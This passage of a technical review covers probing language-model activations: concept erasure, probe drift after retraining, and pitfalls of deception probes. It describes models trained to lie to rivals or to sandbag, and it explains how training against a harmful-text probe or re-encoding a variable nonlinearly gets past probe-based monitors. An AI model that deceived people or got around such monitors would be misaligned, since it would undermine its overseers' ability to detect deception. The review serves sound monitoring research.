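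How much erasure harms the model also depends on the erasure method. When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech test on BERT, the effect was largest at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. In LLaMA-7B, using LEACE to remove parts of speech before every layer raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. SAL, an older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between activations, raised it to 3.24. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69, so this control did not reveal SAL's extra damage.

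LEACE can also do extra damage. It raised the loss of Pythia-12B from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only the overall frequency of each token. Removing part-of-speech information alone shouldn't make a model worse than that.

### Checking an ablation with a frozen probe

Some researchers check an intervention without refitting probes on the edited activations. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained what they call validation probes on BERT's unedited activations. They kept these probes independent of the intervention by training them on different sentences from those used to design it, then applied them to the edited activations without retraining them.

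For methods that remove a property, the researchers call an intervention complete if the validation probe gives every possible value the same probability. With two values, completeness is 1 minus twice the distance between 0.5 and the probability the probe gives either value. They define selectivity, differently from Hewitt and Liang, as how little the intervention changes the probes' outputs for other properties.

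A frozen probe can overestimate or underestimate completeness. If the validation probe uses only the first activation in (y, y), removing that activation gives a completeness of 1, although a refitted probe would recover y perfectly from the second. The probe at the start of this section can produce the opposite error. After the ablation, its score is −1 for every input, which a logistic probe converts to a probability of 0.27. The completeness is then only 0.54, although the probe can no longer distinguish between inputs.

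Canby and colleagues reasonably argue against relying on retrained classifiers, because explaining a model requires knowing whether it already uses a property, not whether further training could teach it to. The model's later layers are frozen, like the validation probe, and a refitted probe may recover information that those layers never use. But the layers don't necessarily use the same direction as the validation probe, so its output can't be treated as a substitute for theirs. Canby and colleagues found that methods for removing a property, including INLP, were far less reliable than methods that change it to another value. Refitting would show how much of that difference comes from information that remains after the removal.

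### Information that survives linear erasure

Linear erasure can succeed on a whole dataset and still leave the property readable within parts of it. Suppose half the statements in a dataset are about cities and half are about animals, and 80% of the city statements and 20% of the animal statements are true. Let the activations be (t, y), where t is +1 for cities and −1 for animals, and y is +1 for true and −1 for false. LEACE turns them into (t − 0.6y, 0).

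| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Animals | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average is 0 for both true statements (0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6) and false ones, so a linear probe fitted to the whole dataset learns nothing. Among the city statements, a threshold at 1 separates true from false perfectly. A nonlinear probe could do the same for the whole dataset, because each of the four numbers occurs only with true statements or only with false ones.

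He and colleagues found this with real chest X-rays. They used LEACE to remove information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which was strongly associated with a diagnosis of collapsed lung. After the erasure, chest tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure had looked successful because a classifier trained on the erased data did worse at finding chest tubes than guessing from the diagnosis. It is therefore worth refitting the probe within each topic or group as well as on the pooled data.

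Nonlinear classifiers can still recover much of the information after linear removal. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors, which reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating words by gender association from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Another kind of nonlinear classifier scored at chance on the same vectors, so one nonlinear probe's failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) tried to prevent a chosen nonlinear classifier from recovering gender. This worked reasonably well against that classifier, but others could still recover it.

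Later layers can also recover a property that was removed from an earlier one. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes scored only 6 to 13 percentage points below normal. The model could have rebuilt the information from nonlinear traces or from neighbouring words. Refitting a probe at the ablated layer doesn't detect this recovery, so a researcher who finds no change in behaviour should also refit probes at later layers.

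A model that is trained during the erasure has more opportunity to encode the information another way. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a model trained while a projection removed the linear encoding of one variable. The model learned a new linear encoding. When the researchers updated the projection at intervals to remove that as well, the model could switch to a nonlinear encoding. Linear probes then missed the variable, although the model was still using it and a small neural network could recover it with an R² of 0.99.

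## When an old probe fails on a retrained model, is the information gone?

Even without ablation, a probe fitted on one checkpoint may score much lower on a later one after further training. Often the information is still there, and a new probe fitted on the later checkpoint decodes the property about as well as the old probe once did. The change is drift if only the old probe fails, and collapse if new probes fail too.

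### Why further training breaks old probes

Training adjusts all of a model's layers together to improve its output, and the training objective doesn't normally depend on the probe. Training can therefore make the old probe fail without harming the output, for example by rotating the residual stream.

Changes other than rotations can also leave a property just as decodable. Suppose training replaces every activation vector h with Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix and c is a constant vector. Unlike a rotation, A can stretch some directions, shrink others and change the angles between them. If the old probe has weights w, a new probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀw gives Ah the score w · h, so with the right offset it reproduces the old scores exactly.

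If the matrix A isn't invertible, it can destroy information. For example, a matrix that turns (y, z) into (y, 0) deletes z, and no probe can recover it. Real losses can also be gradual. Shrinking z to a hundredth of its size is invertible, but z becomes very hard to find if the noise around it doesn't shrink too.

### Restoring old probes without labels

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found both drift and collapse in small language models. In three training runs, probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Dingeto fitted an affine alignment map (a matrix plus a constant offset) on about 7,000 pairs of activation vectors. With this map, the old probes regained their original performance.

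The map also worked between models trained from different random seeds, where probes from one model, applied directly, recovered no information from another. Dingeto reports success in all nine cases, but only three seem to involve further training. The other six are pairs of separately trained models.

Dingeto restricted the map in several ways to see what kind of change had occurred. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Maps that could change only one or four dimensions recovered almost nothing, while a non-rotational change in 16 to 64 dimensions recovered nearly all of it. So if rotation alone fails to restore accuracy, that isn't evidence that the information is lost. These results come from three pairs of models, only one of which involved further training. Duan's results on larger models support the general result, since alignment was enough in all 111 cases that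 needed a repair.

### What an alignment map adds to a refit

Unlike a labelled refit, an alignment map can't succeed by learning the property from labels. It also helps when labelled examples are scarce, because the researcher can fit the map on any text.

The map needs paired inputs, so the researcher must have kept the old model or its activations. She also needs enough pairs to avoid overfitting. Dingeto's 7,000 pairs are plenty for a layer with a few hundred activations, but too few for one with 4,096 unless the researcher penalizes large weights.

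The map can still rely on a shortcut, because the old activations act as a kind of label. Suppose again that 80% of statements about cities and 20% of statements about animals are true. The new model no longer encodes whether each statement is true, but it still encodes the topic as t, which is +1 for cities and −1 for animals. The map's best prediction of the old truth activation is 0.6t. Applied to this prediction, the old probe classifies every city statement as true and every animal statement as false. It is right 80% of the time, even though the new activations contain no information about truth beyond what the topic predicts.

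Refitting the probe with labels would lead to the same mistake. The researcher can catch it by scoring the aligned probe within each topic, or avoid it by fitting the map on text in which topic and truth are unrelated.

A successful map also doesn't show that the new encoding developed from the old one. Mapping worked between Dingeto's separately trained models, which had no common encoding to start from.

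### When new probes fail as well

Dingeto's collapse cases come from models trained on synthetic stories with a fixed set of details, such as a character's name, a place and an object. An additional training objective pulled the activations towards a reconstruction of themselves. The reconstruction left out some details, so this removed them from the activations, much as (y, z) becomes (y, 0). At every strength of the objective Dingeto tested, the details became less decodable, even with new probes.

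Dingeto concludes that the information was gone and not merely rotated. The result supports this for linear decodability at the layer and token Dingeto measured. But the models predicted text as well as before, and some of the stories mention the character's name again later. The models could presumably still get the name by attending to the earlier words, so it was probably not lost to the models as a whole.

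A second experiment shows the loss step by step. Dingeto trained Pythia-160M together with extra linear classifiers, which made it easy to decode from one layer whether each of 64 common words had appeared in the recent text. Dingeto then removed the classifiers, trained the model further on ordinary text, and fitted new probes at each checkpoint. A control model had the same training but never had the classifiers. The table shows the new probes' AUROC, with two values for the 64 words because Dingeto scored them in two groups.

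| Further training steps | The 64 words | The 64 words, control model | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 and 0.992 | 0.768 and 0.796 | 0.808 |
| 250 | 0.827 and 0.849 | 0.769 and 0.795 | 0.805 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 and 0.823 | 0.771 and 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 and 0.812 | 0.770 and 0.793 | 0.802 |

Most of the advantage disappeared within 250 steps. Drift can't easily explain this, because Dingeto refitted the probes every time. The scores for other words barely changed, so the probing procedure still worked and the training hadn't damaged the activations in general.

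Further training on new text from the original collection led to almost the same final scores, 0.790 and 0.811, as further training on text from a different collection, so the change of collection does not seem to have caused the decline. When Dingeto instead kept the classifiers and applied their objective at every tenth step, the scores ended at 0.849 and 0.900. Each of these results comes from a single run.

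### When both scores fall

Many results are less clear-cut, including those in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Its prompts list pairs of words, add distracting text and then ask which word was paired with a given one. A probe reads the answer from the activations at the last token. During reinforcement learning on a coding reward, the refitted probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.792, and the frozen probe's fell further, to 0.714. The refitted probe's drop could reflect lost information and the frozen probe's additional drop could reflect rotation, but the results don't clearly separate the two.

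The paper declines to do this, and the toy network shows why. Let the activations be (y, 0) plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, so that the frozen probe starts with an AUROC of 0.92. Two quite different changes then give the same pair of scores:

| Change | Frozen AUROC | Refitted AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The signal rotates by 30° and shrinks to 82% of its length | 0.84 | 0.88 |
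| The signal stays the same, but both activations gain the same extra noise, with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The extra noise doesn't rotate the signal. The refitted probe beats the frozen one because it subtracts half of the second activation from the first, which cancels some of the shared noise. A researcher with only the two scores couldn't tell whether the signal had rotated or the noise had increased. Another possibility is the stretching that Dingeto found, which is neither rotation nor loss.

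The refitted probe's decline is also less certain than the frozen probe's. It comes from one training run, and elsewhere the paper reports no detectable trend for a refitted probe on the same run. As the paper notes, the lack of a detectable trend doesn't prove that the information stayed constant.

Further training can also make a property easier to decode. In OLMo-2-7B, probe accuracy for the same kind of word pair rose from 0.787 in the base model to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Accuracy changed little in the later stages. In all these cases, the refitted probe started well above chance, unlike the forum post's fresh probe, which rose from 0.472 to 0.528 and so offers little evidence of either drift or loss.

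### Moving both classes past the threshold

Drift is usually a side effect of training, but a developer can also train a model directly against a probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned models to lower their scores on probes for harmful text. With a frozen linear probe, the average score fell for both harmful and benign completions, until the harmful average dropped below the threshold of zero. In a Llama 3 8B model, the harmful and benign activations shifted together in the direction that lowers the probe's score, but they stayed separable from each other.

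This is the same kind of shift as in the five cases worked by hand, but in the opposite direction. The training objective may explain why both groups moved together. It penalised all tokens that scored above −1, whether the completion was harmful or benign, and pushed their activations in the same direction.

New probes fitted to the shifted activations did about as well as probes had before the training. The best AUROC across layers was 0.89 before and 0.90 after on Llama, and 0.88 both times on Mistral 7B. With 250 test examples per class, each score has a standard error of about 0.015, so the difference on Llama is within the noise. A frozen probe in this situation may need only a new threshold.

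When the researchers kept updating the probe during training, its weight vector rotated by up to about 90°, yet new probes on the final models still scored within 0.01 of probes on the base models. The angle is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two probes fitted on different samples from the same checkpoint can point in different directions, especially when there are thousands of weights and few examples.

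### From a base model to its successors

Monitoring takes less work if a probe fitted on a base model also works on models built from it. For each base model, Tsatsos tested one instruction-tuned successor and one distilled successor, made by fine-tuning the base model on reasoning written by a stronger model. The frozen probes kept nearly the same AUROC on XSTest, although the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°.

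The probes also held up on OR-Bench, where AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053 from base model to successor. Tsatsos compared each base model and its successors on the same prompts, so differences in the text can't explain these changes.

The amount of rotation was a poor predictor of accuracy. If rotation were the only cause of the loss, the distilled models' probes would have kept 82% to 86% of their separation between the classes, but they kept 88% to 98%. The rotation was also not specific to safety. In the distilled models, 38 control directions, which Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety, rotated by comparable amounts.

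The kind of training doesn't reliably predict whether an old probe will still work either. Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 to the base model's for each prompt. Yet in the word-pair study, reinforcement learning on code lowered the frozen probe's accuracy by 0.150. The two studies used different models and probed for different properties, so whether a probe still works in one case is weak evidence about the other.

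The token position matters too. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on German texts written by people or by AI. Each prompt contained a text followed by a question about who had written it. Laubrock trained authorship probes on one version of each model and tested them on the other, in both directions. The probes used activations either from the text itself or from the last token, where the model produces its answer.

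Laubrock reports sensitivity as d′, which can be converted to AUROC. A d′ of 0 is chance, 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and 2 to 0.92. For activations from the text, moving a probe to the other version lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. The drop was small partly because the test was too easy. 89% of the probes' scores on the textbook summaries and 67% on the newspaper articles were at the maximum Laubrock could measure. The short chat messages were harder, with original scores of 1.30 to 2.48, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16.

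At the last token, the loss in d′ grew with depth. In the upper third of the layers, it averaged 0.7 to 1.9 across the three sets of texts. A drop in d′ from 2 to 1 lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.76. Laubrock rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads, so that the test would measure only changes in direction. A probe reused without this rescaling might do even worse.

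Probes trained and tested on the post-trained models could still decode authorship at the last token, so most of the transfer loss seems to be drift, meaning that post-training changed how the models encode authorship there. But in four of the six model families, post-training also made authorship harder to decode, as these new probes did worse than new probes on the base models for at least one set of texts. The largest decline was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. OLMo 2 had no decline, and Apertus got worse on the chat messages but better on the newspaper articles.

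Tsatsos gave the models prompts without a chat template and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt, so the probes used activations from the text of the request. A probe at the position where the model is about to answer could perform worse after the same fine-tuning, so Tsatsos's results may not apply to it.

Changing the type of text can reduce a probe's performance more than retraining the model does. When Laubrock trained probes on newspaper articles and applied them to chat messages in the same Gemma 3 model, the median d′ was about −0.5, an AUROC of roughly 0.37. The probes tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. A developer who releases a new model and sees an old probe fail on new users' prompts should therefore run those prompts through the old model too. If the probe also fails there, the retraining may have contributed little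 to the failure.

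## Can refitting create a difference that is not in the model?

Refitting gives each condition its own probe, so two refitted scores can differ because the probes learned different things, even when the property is equally easy to decode in both conditions. The risk is greatest when the training examples are consistent with more than one property the probe could learn.

### Two labels that always agree

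The problem is clearest in Jayabahu's game, where the model should tell allies a secret bit and tell rivals its opposite. In the main version, the prompt states the bit and gives a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model answers with a single letter. The letters change on every trial, so the probe can't succeed by learning which letter comes next.

On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer always agree, so labelling by either gives the same training set and the same probe. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between labels "perfect aliasing". Testing on held-out ally trials can't show which label the probe reads, because the labels agree there too.

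On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which ties the probe's two possible AUROCs together. Suppose it gives four rival trials the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and their true bits are 0, 1, 0 and 1. Of the four ways to pair a 1 with a 0, the 1 has the higher score in only one (0.6 against 0.5), so the AUROC for the true bit is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, every 1 becomes a 0 and every 0 a 1. The three pairs that were in the wrong order are now in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. With ties counted as half, the same swap works for any set of scores, so

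AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1

Jayabahu checked this on 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error. The equation follows from the labels alone, so the check tests only the code. The equation also means that "the truth probe scored 0.006" and "the answer probe scored 0.994" describe the same result.

The 0.006 is an average over three training runs, measured at the final layer of Gemma-2-9B after reinforcement learning had taught the model to answer falsely on every rival trial tested. Probes trained on both roles, with the true bit as the label, scored 1.000 in all three runs, so the bit was still linearly decodable.

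The probes trained on both roles had more examples (700 instead of about 350), and those examples included rival trials with the correct labels. The labelled rival trials probably mattered more than the number of examples, because more ally trials could not have determined which label the probe learned to predict. Training on 350 trials in total from both roles would have tested this, but Jayabahu did not run a version with equal numbers.

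The better probe can't have learned to read the prescribed answer and reverse it for rivals from the answer and the role alone. A linear probe would have to multiply one by the other, which it can't do, as in the earlier example with activations (u, u × y). The better probe also isn't the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. At the final layer of four reward-trained models, the two probes' directions were 54° to 58° apart, rather than the 180° that a reversal would produce.

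Aliasing does not force an ally-fitted probe to follow the prescribed answer. In the Gemma runs, ally-fitted probes read the true bit well in the middle layers and reversed only in later ones. Jayabahu also trained Llama-3.1-8B twice on the same task with different step and batch sizes. Although the training labels were equally ambiguous for both models, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.056 on the one that learned to lie to rivals and 0.815 on the one that learned to give rivals the same bit every time.

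### How a small change can reverse a refit

An ambiguous training set makes the refitted probe sensitive to details unrelated to the researcher's question. Suppose one activation carries the true bit and another carries the prescribed answer, both coded as +1 or −1, with independent noise. In condition A, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 in the first activation and 0.5 in the second. In condition B, the values are swapped.

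The best linear probe for ally trials gives more weight to the less noisy activation, with weights proportional to (6.25, 4) in condition A and (4, 6.25) in condition B. On rival trials the two activations have opposite signs, so the larger weight determines which way the probe ranks those trials.

| Probe | Tested in | Ally AUROC | Rival AUROC for the true bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on ally trials in A | A | 1.00 | 0.84 |
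| Fitted on ally trials in B | B | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Fitted on ally trials in A, then frozen | B | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Fitted on both roles in B | B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The signal for the true bit is the same in both conditions, and only the noise differs slightly. But a researcher who refitted the probe on ally trials would see the score fall from 0.84 to 0.16, and might conclude that condition B had reversed the model's representation of truth.

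Jayabahu found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, using fifteen wordings of an instruction about how to treat rivals. The model kept the same weights throughout and answered with the bit itself instead of a letter. Probes refitted on ally trials for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A probe fitted on ally trials under one reference wording, then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other fourteen wordings.

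The 0.080 came from the most forceful wording, which told the model to lie to rivals every time. The frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same rival trials, so the true bit was still linearly decodable there. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation would not have revealed a problem with either.

The refitted probes' scores alone could be mistaken for an effect of instruction strength, since they were 1.000, 0.790, 0.998, 1.000 and 0.080 from the weakest of five wordings to the strongest. How often the model lied doesn't explain the scores either. Under two of the fifteen wordings, it lied to rivals on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials, but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, respectively. Among the twelve pairs of wordings with lying rates within five percentage points of each other, the refitted scores differed by a median of 0.335. For the ten of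 those pairs that also had frozen scores, the frozen scores differed by a median of 0.025.

The wording did change the model's activations. From layer 16 onwards, all fourteen wordings moved the activations further from their values under the reference wording on rival trials than on ally trials. But the drop to 0.080 does not mean that the information about the true bit was lost or reversed.

The frozen probe's stability also depends on a reference wording that happened to work well. If Jayabahu had used the most forceful wording as the reference, the frozen probe would have been one that scores 0.080 on its own rival trials. Jayabahu did not try other references. The frozen probe was also less reliable on ally trials, where its accuracy fell below 100% for four wordings, with a low of 79.2%.

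A comparison between models can mislead in a similar way when the models behave differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-fitted probe scored 0.000 after reward training but 0.985 to 0.998 when the model was only instructed to lie. The instructed model lied to rivals on only 73.5% of trials, so this gap does not by itself show that training hides the truth and instructions don't. In eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models that played the game perfectly under both methods, the probe scored 0.000 every time. Jayabahu reasonably treats this as a failure to reproduce the difference, since no Llama pair with matched behaviour was available.

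### When the frozen probe misleads

The opposite happened when Jayabahu moved frozen probes to the version of the game with an inferred bit. Their score fell to 0.282, although refitted probes reached 1.000. The frozen probes had been trained on both allies and rivals, which separated the truth from the prescribed answer, but they still did not work on the new task. A researcher with only the frozen score might have concluded that the model never worked out the inferred bit.

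A related control shows that a frozen probe can pick up something other than the bit. In the inferred version, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first is longer, or in other trials, if the first is shorter. Jayabahu trained a probe only on trials with the "longer" rule, where the bit always matches whether the first queue is longer. It scored 1.000 by layer 8. On trials with the "shorter" rule, the frozen probe scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20, so it had learned whether the first queue was longer, regardless of the rule.

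A probe refitted on the "shorter" trials scored 1.000 from layer 16 onwards. Jayabahu takes this to mean that the frozen direction failed while the true bit remained decodable. That is correct for those trials, but the score is weak evidence that the model had applied the rule. With only the "shorter" rule, which queue is longer still determines the bit, but in reverse, so the refitted probe could have used the same shortcut with the opposite sign. A probe trained on trials with both rules was still near chance at layer 16, with an AUROC of 0.530.

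By layer 28, something in the activations did follow the bit itself. The probe trained on the "longer" rule scored 0.939 on "shorter" trials, and the probe trained on both rules scored 0.984 on new templates.

### Training on examples where the labels disagree

Refitting a probe on only ally trials or only rival trials can't settle whether it reads the truth or the prescribed answer. The two always match in ally trials and always differ in rival trials. A probe trained only on rival trials can therefore recover the true bit by reading the false prescribed answer and reversing it.

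The same applies to the invented experiment with the liar prompt. Suppose the model lies about every statement, and a probe refitted under that prompt scores 0.93. The researcher wanted to know whether truth is linearly decodable under the prompt, and the score shows that it is. But the probe may be decoding the answer the model is about to give and reversing it, so the score doesn't show that the model represents the truth separately from the planned lie.

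She can fix this with mixed fitting, which means training one probe on statements under both prompts, always with the truth as the label. The planned answer matches the truth under one prompt and contradicts it under the other, so a probe that detects only the planned answer will get about half the examples wrong. She should report the score for each prompt separately, because an average could hide a failure on one.

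Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, dealt with a similar ambiguity in ordinary true and false statements. True affirmative statements separated from false ones along one direction in the activations, and true negated statements separated from false ones along another. A probe trained only on affirmative statements picks up a mixture of a general truth direction and one that depends on whether the statement is negated. Bürger et al. separated these two directions by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

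Mixed fitting rules out an alternative label only if that label differs from the truth somewhere in the training set. For example, if true statements are longer than false ones under both prompts, the probe can still use length. Mixed fitting also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, and steering along the mixed-fitted direction had almost no effect on the reward-trained Gemma model's answers.

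### When there are no labelled lies

The main practical obstacle to mixed fitting is that it needs labelled examples of the model lying, and a developer who wants to monitor a model for deception may not have any yet. Jayabahu offers no way to identify a truth probe without them.

Choosing an earlier layer may help. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes in the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

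Jayabahu's results agree. In one Llama training run, a middle-layer probe fitted on ally trials classified every rival trial correctly at all 41 checkpoints, while the final-layer probe's AUROC fell to 0.000. This makes the middle layers a sensible default, but a researcher with only truthful examples still cannot check whether a particular probe tracks the truth.

Another option is to create deceptive examples with instructions. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested whether they detected realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. The training label in this design is which instruction the model received. Whether that label is also a label for lying depends on the model's behaviour. On trials where the deceptive instruction asks for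 a lie, with equally many trials under each instruction, the two labels agree at the rate

½ × [(1 − lying rate under the honest instruction) + lying rate under the deceptive instruction]

If the model always follows the instruction, the compliance rate is 1 and the labels are aliased again. To separate them, the researcher needs trials in which the model did not follow the instruction. If the model follows the deceptive instruction 95% of the time, she would need about 500 trials with that instruction to get 25 in which it does not. Qwen2.5-14B complied in all 1,490 of Jayabahu's trials, so there were no non-compliant trials to compare.

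Gemma-2-9B disobeyed more often. Jayabahu held out each of five wordings in turn, training instruction probes on the other four and testing them on the one held out. Two of the held-out wordings produced enough disobedience to compare obedient and disobedient trials. At the final layer, the AUROC for separating them was 0.607 for one wording and 0.080 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. The training and test wordings both differed between the two cases, so the reason for the reversal is unclear, but neither probe could serve as a general lie detector.

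### How much the training prompts matter

The choice of instructions can affect a deception probe more than any other choice a researcher makes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to tell whether a factual statement followed an honest or a deceptive system prompt. They left the end of each statement out of the activations so the probes could not learn whether the statement was true.

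One study varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens averaged, then scored every probe on the same validation examples. The pair of prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%, which left 23.6% unexplained. In Llama 3.3 70B, the pair of prompts accounted for 71.0%.

The validation responses and their activations stayed the same in this experiment, so changing the prompts changed only the probe. Most of the variation in the scores therefore came from how the researchers fitted the probes. If they had also tested each probe in a different condition, they could easily have mistaken this variation for a difference between the conditions.

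Each factor's share depends on how widely the researchers varied it, so the 70.6% won't necessarily hold elsewhere. On Gemma, they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31 of 42, and including very early layers would probably have raised the share attributed to layer choice.

The effect can be large. On one test set of responses in which models lied about well-known facts under pressure, a probe trained with the standard pair of prompts had an AUROC of 0.374. Training with a pair that contrasted inconvenient truths with convenient falsehoods raised this to 0.697 on the same responses. Natarajan and colleagues picked that pair after seeing the results, but it was also the best on nine of ten random halves of the data, so luck in the selection can't explain much of the gain.

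The score of 0.374 also doesn't mean that the activations lacked the information needed to separate the classes. Probes trained on part of each test set and scored on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Those probes may have relied on cues specific to each set, so their scores are stronger evidence that the classes differ than that the model represents deception.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because changing the facts hardly mattered. That result would also be expected if the probes partly detect the wording of the instruction. In Jayabahu's version of the design, probes distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings, even though the inserted responses stated no value and so could not be lies.

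### A result that depended on the tokens averaged

The choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variance in those 2,000 probes, but it can still reverse a particular result. In a 2026 forum post, the author trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for honest and deceptive role-playing responses, then tested them on its activations for responses from sandbagging tests, in which a model deliberately underperforms. The author also replaced each of the 912 test responses with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer, and compared two ways of averaging the activations.

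| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

The same replacement raised the AUROC by 0.207 with one method and lowered it by 0.192 with the other. The code had assembled some training responses incorrectly, but later correcting this error changed the gap between the two effects only from 0.400 to 0.395.

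Each row uses a single frozen probe, so the change within a row comes from the activations. The contrast between the rows is harder to interpret because the author fitted a separate probe for each method. Scoring each probe on activations averaged the other way would show whether the probe or the averaging was responsible. The author's 95% interval for the gap, 0.350 to 0.448, comes from resampling the test responses, so it leaves out any variation from refitting.

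The small share in the larger experiment doesn't contradict this result. Natarajan and colleagues compared five choices of tokens, none of which used only the last few words of a response. An effect can also be large on one pair of datasets and still account for a small share of the total variance. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had made a response count as sandbagging, so even a perfect deception probe might have scored lower.

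## Does a successful refit show that the model uses the information?

The model's later layers may not use the activations that a refitted probe reads, or may use them incorrectly. No refit control can rule this out, because two models could be identical up to the probed layer and differ only afterwards. Their probe scores would all be the same, even if only one model used the information.

When Laubrock asked language models whether negated statements were true, probes decoded the truth almost perfectly in every model, but the answers of several base models didn't reflect it until post-training corrected them. In another experiment, Laubrock expanded a model's fine-tuning data with 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who had written news texts. The model's answers about authorship improved for newspaper and textbook texts but reversed for chat messages, while probes on the texts themselves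 changed little.

### Wrong answers from scores that contain the right one

When a probe can read the right answer but the model gives a wrong one, the model has not necessarily lost the information on the way to its output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example. Suppose the correct answer Z is either 0 or 1, and the model's final activation is Z itself. The model scores answer 0 as 0 and answer 1 as Z − 2, then outputs the answer with the higher score. It always outputs 0, even though the score for answer 1 still depends on Z.

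| Correct answer Z | Score for answer 0 | Score for answer 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the final activation is right every time, but so is a classifier that uses only the second score. The scores therefore contain the information, and the model errs because it chooses the higher one.

A fairer test compares a classifier trained on the final activations with one trained on the model's scores. The study tried this on Pythia-1.4B with its word-pair task. On 193 trials that the model got wrong, the activation classifier was 14.0% accurate and the score classifier 18.1%. Guessing among the six words in the prompt would give 16.7%, so neither classifier had learned to find the answer, and the comparison can't show where the information went. Each classifier had only 20 training examples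 per word and was tested on a new prompt wording.

The study also tried to correct the model's errors by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. The direction pointed from the model's wrong answer towards another answer. At the last checkpoint, steering towards the right answer corrected 241 of 271 errors. Steering towards the probe's answer corrected 174, and a random direction of the same length corrected 21. The choice of direction clearly mattered. But the added vector was half as long as the activation vector, and a model may respond to such a large change even if the smaller natural variation along that direction has no effect.

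### Steering in the secret-bit game

Jayabahu steered models along the directions of two probes in the game where they should lie to rivals. The probe fitted on both roles decoded the true bit perfectly, while the probe fitted only on ally trials ranked rival trials in reverse. In the reward-trained Gemma model, adding the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation vector.

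A Gemma model that was only instructed to lie was easier to steer. When the secret bit was 1, it told rivals the truth on 41.9% of trials without steering. Pushing in either direction along the better probe's weights moved this rate between 36.5% and 52.4%, while pushing along the ally-fitted probe's weights moved it between 16.1% and 92.9%. The ally-fitted probe therefore had more effect on behaviour, at least at this layer, even though it read the truth less accurately. At an earlier layer, large pushes along either probe's weights completely controlled the answer.

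Neither result shows whether the model uses the true bit. Jayabahu added the same push on every trial, whatever the bit was. The model's answers to rivals would shift towards one value whether the push made it treat the bit as 1 every time or merely made it favour one answer. In both cases the model would become more truthful for one value of the bit and less truthful for the other, which is what Jayabahu saw in the version with an inferred bit.

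Steering on ally trials could help separate these explanations, but Jayabahu steered only rival trials. If steering makes the model treat the bit as 1, the model should answer 1 to allies and 0 to rivals, whereas if steering biases it towards a particular answer, it should give both the same answer. This test would require steering before the layer where the model combines the bit with the listener's role.

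### How regularisation changes a probe's direction

A probe can also score well with a direction that does almost nothing when a researcher intervenes along it. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain how this happens with probes that predict a number, such as a year of birth. They describe the activations using principal components, which are directions along which the activations vary independently in the linear sense. The probe's weight on each component is

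w = c / (v + λ/n)

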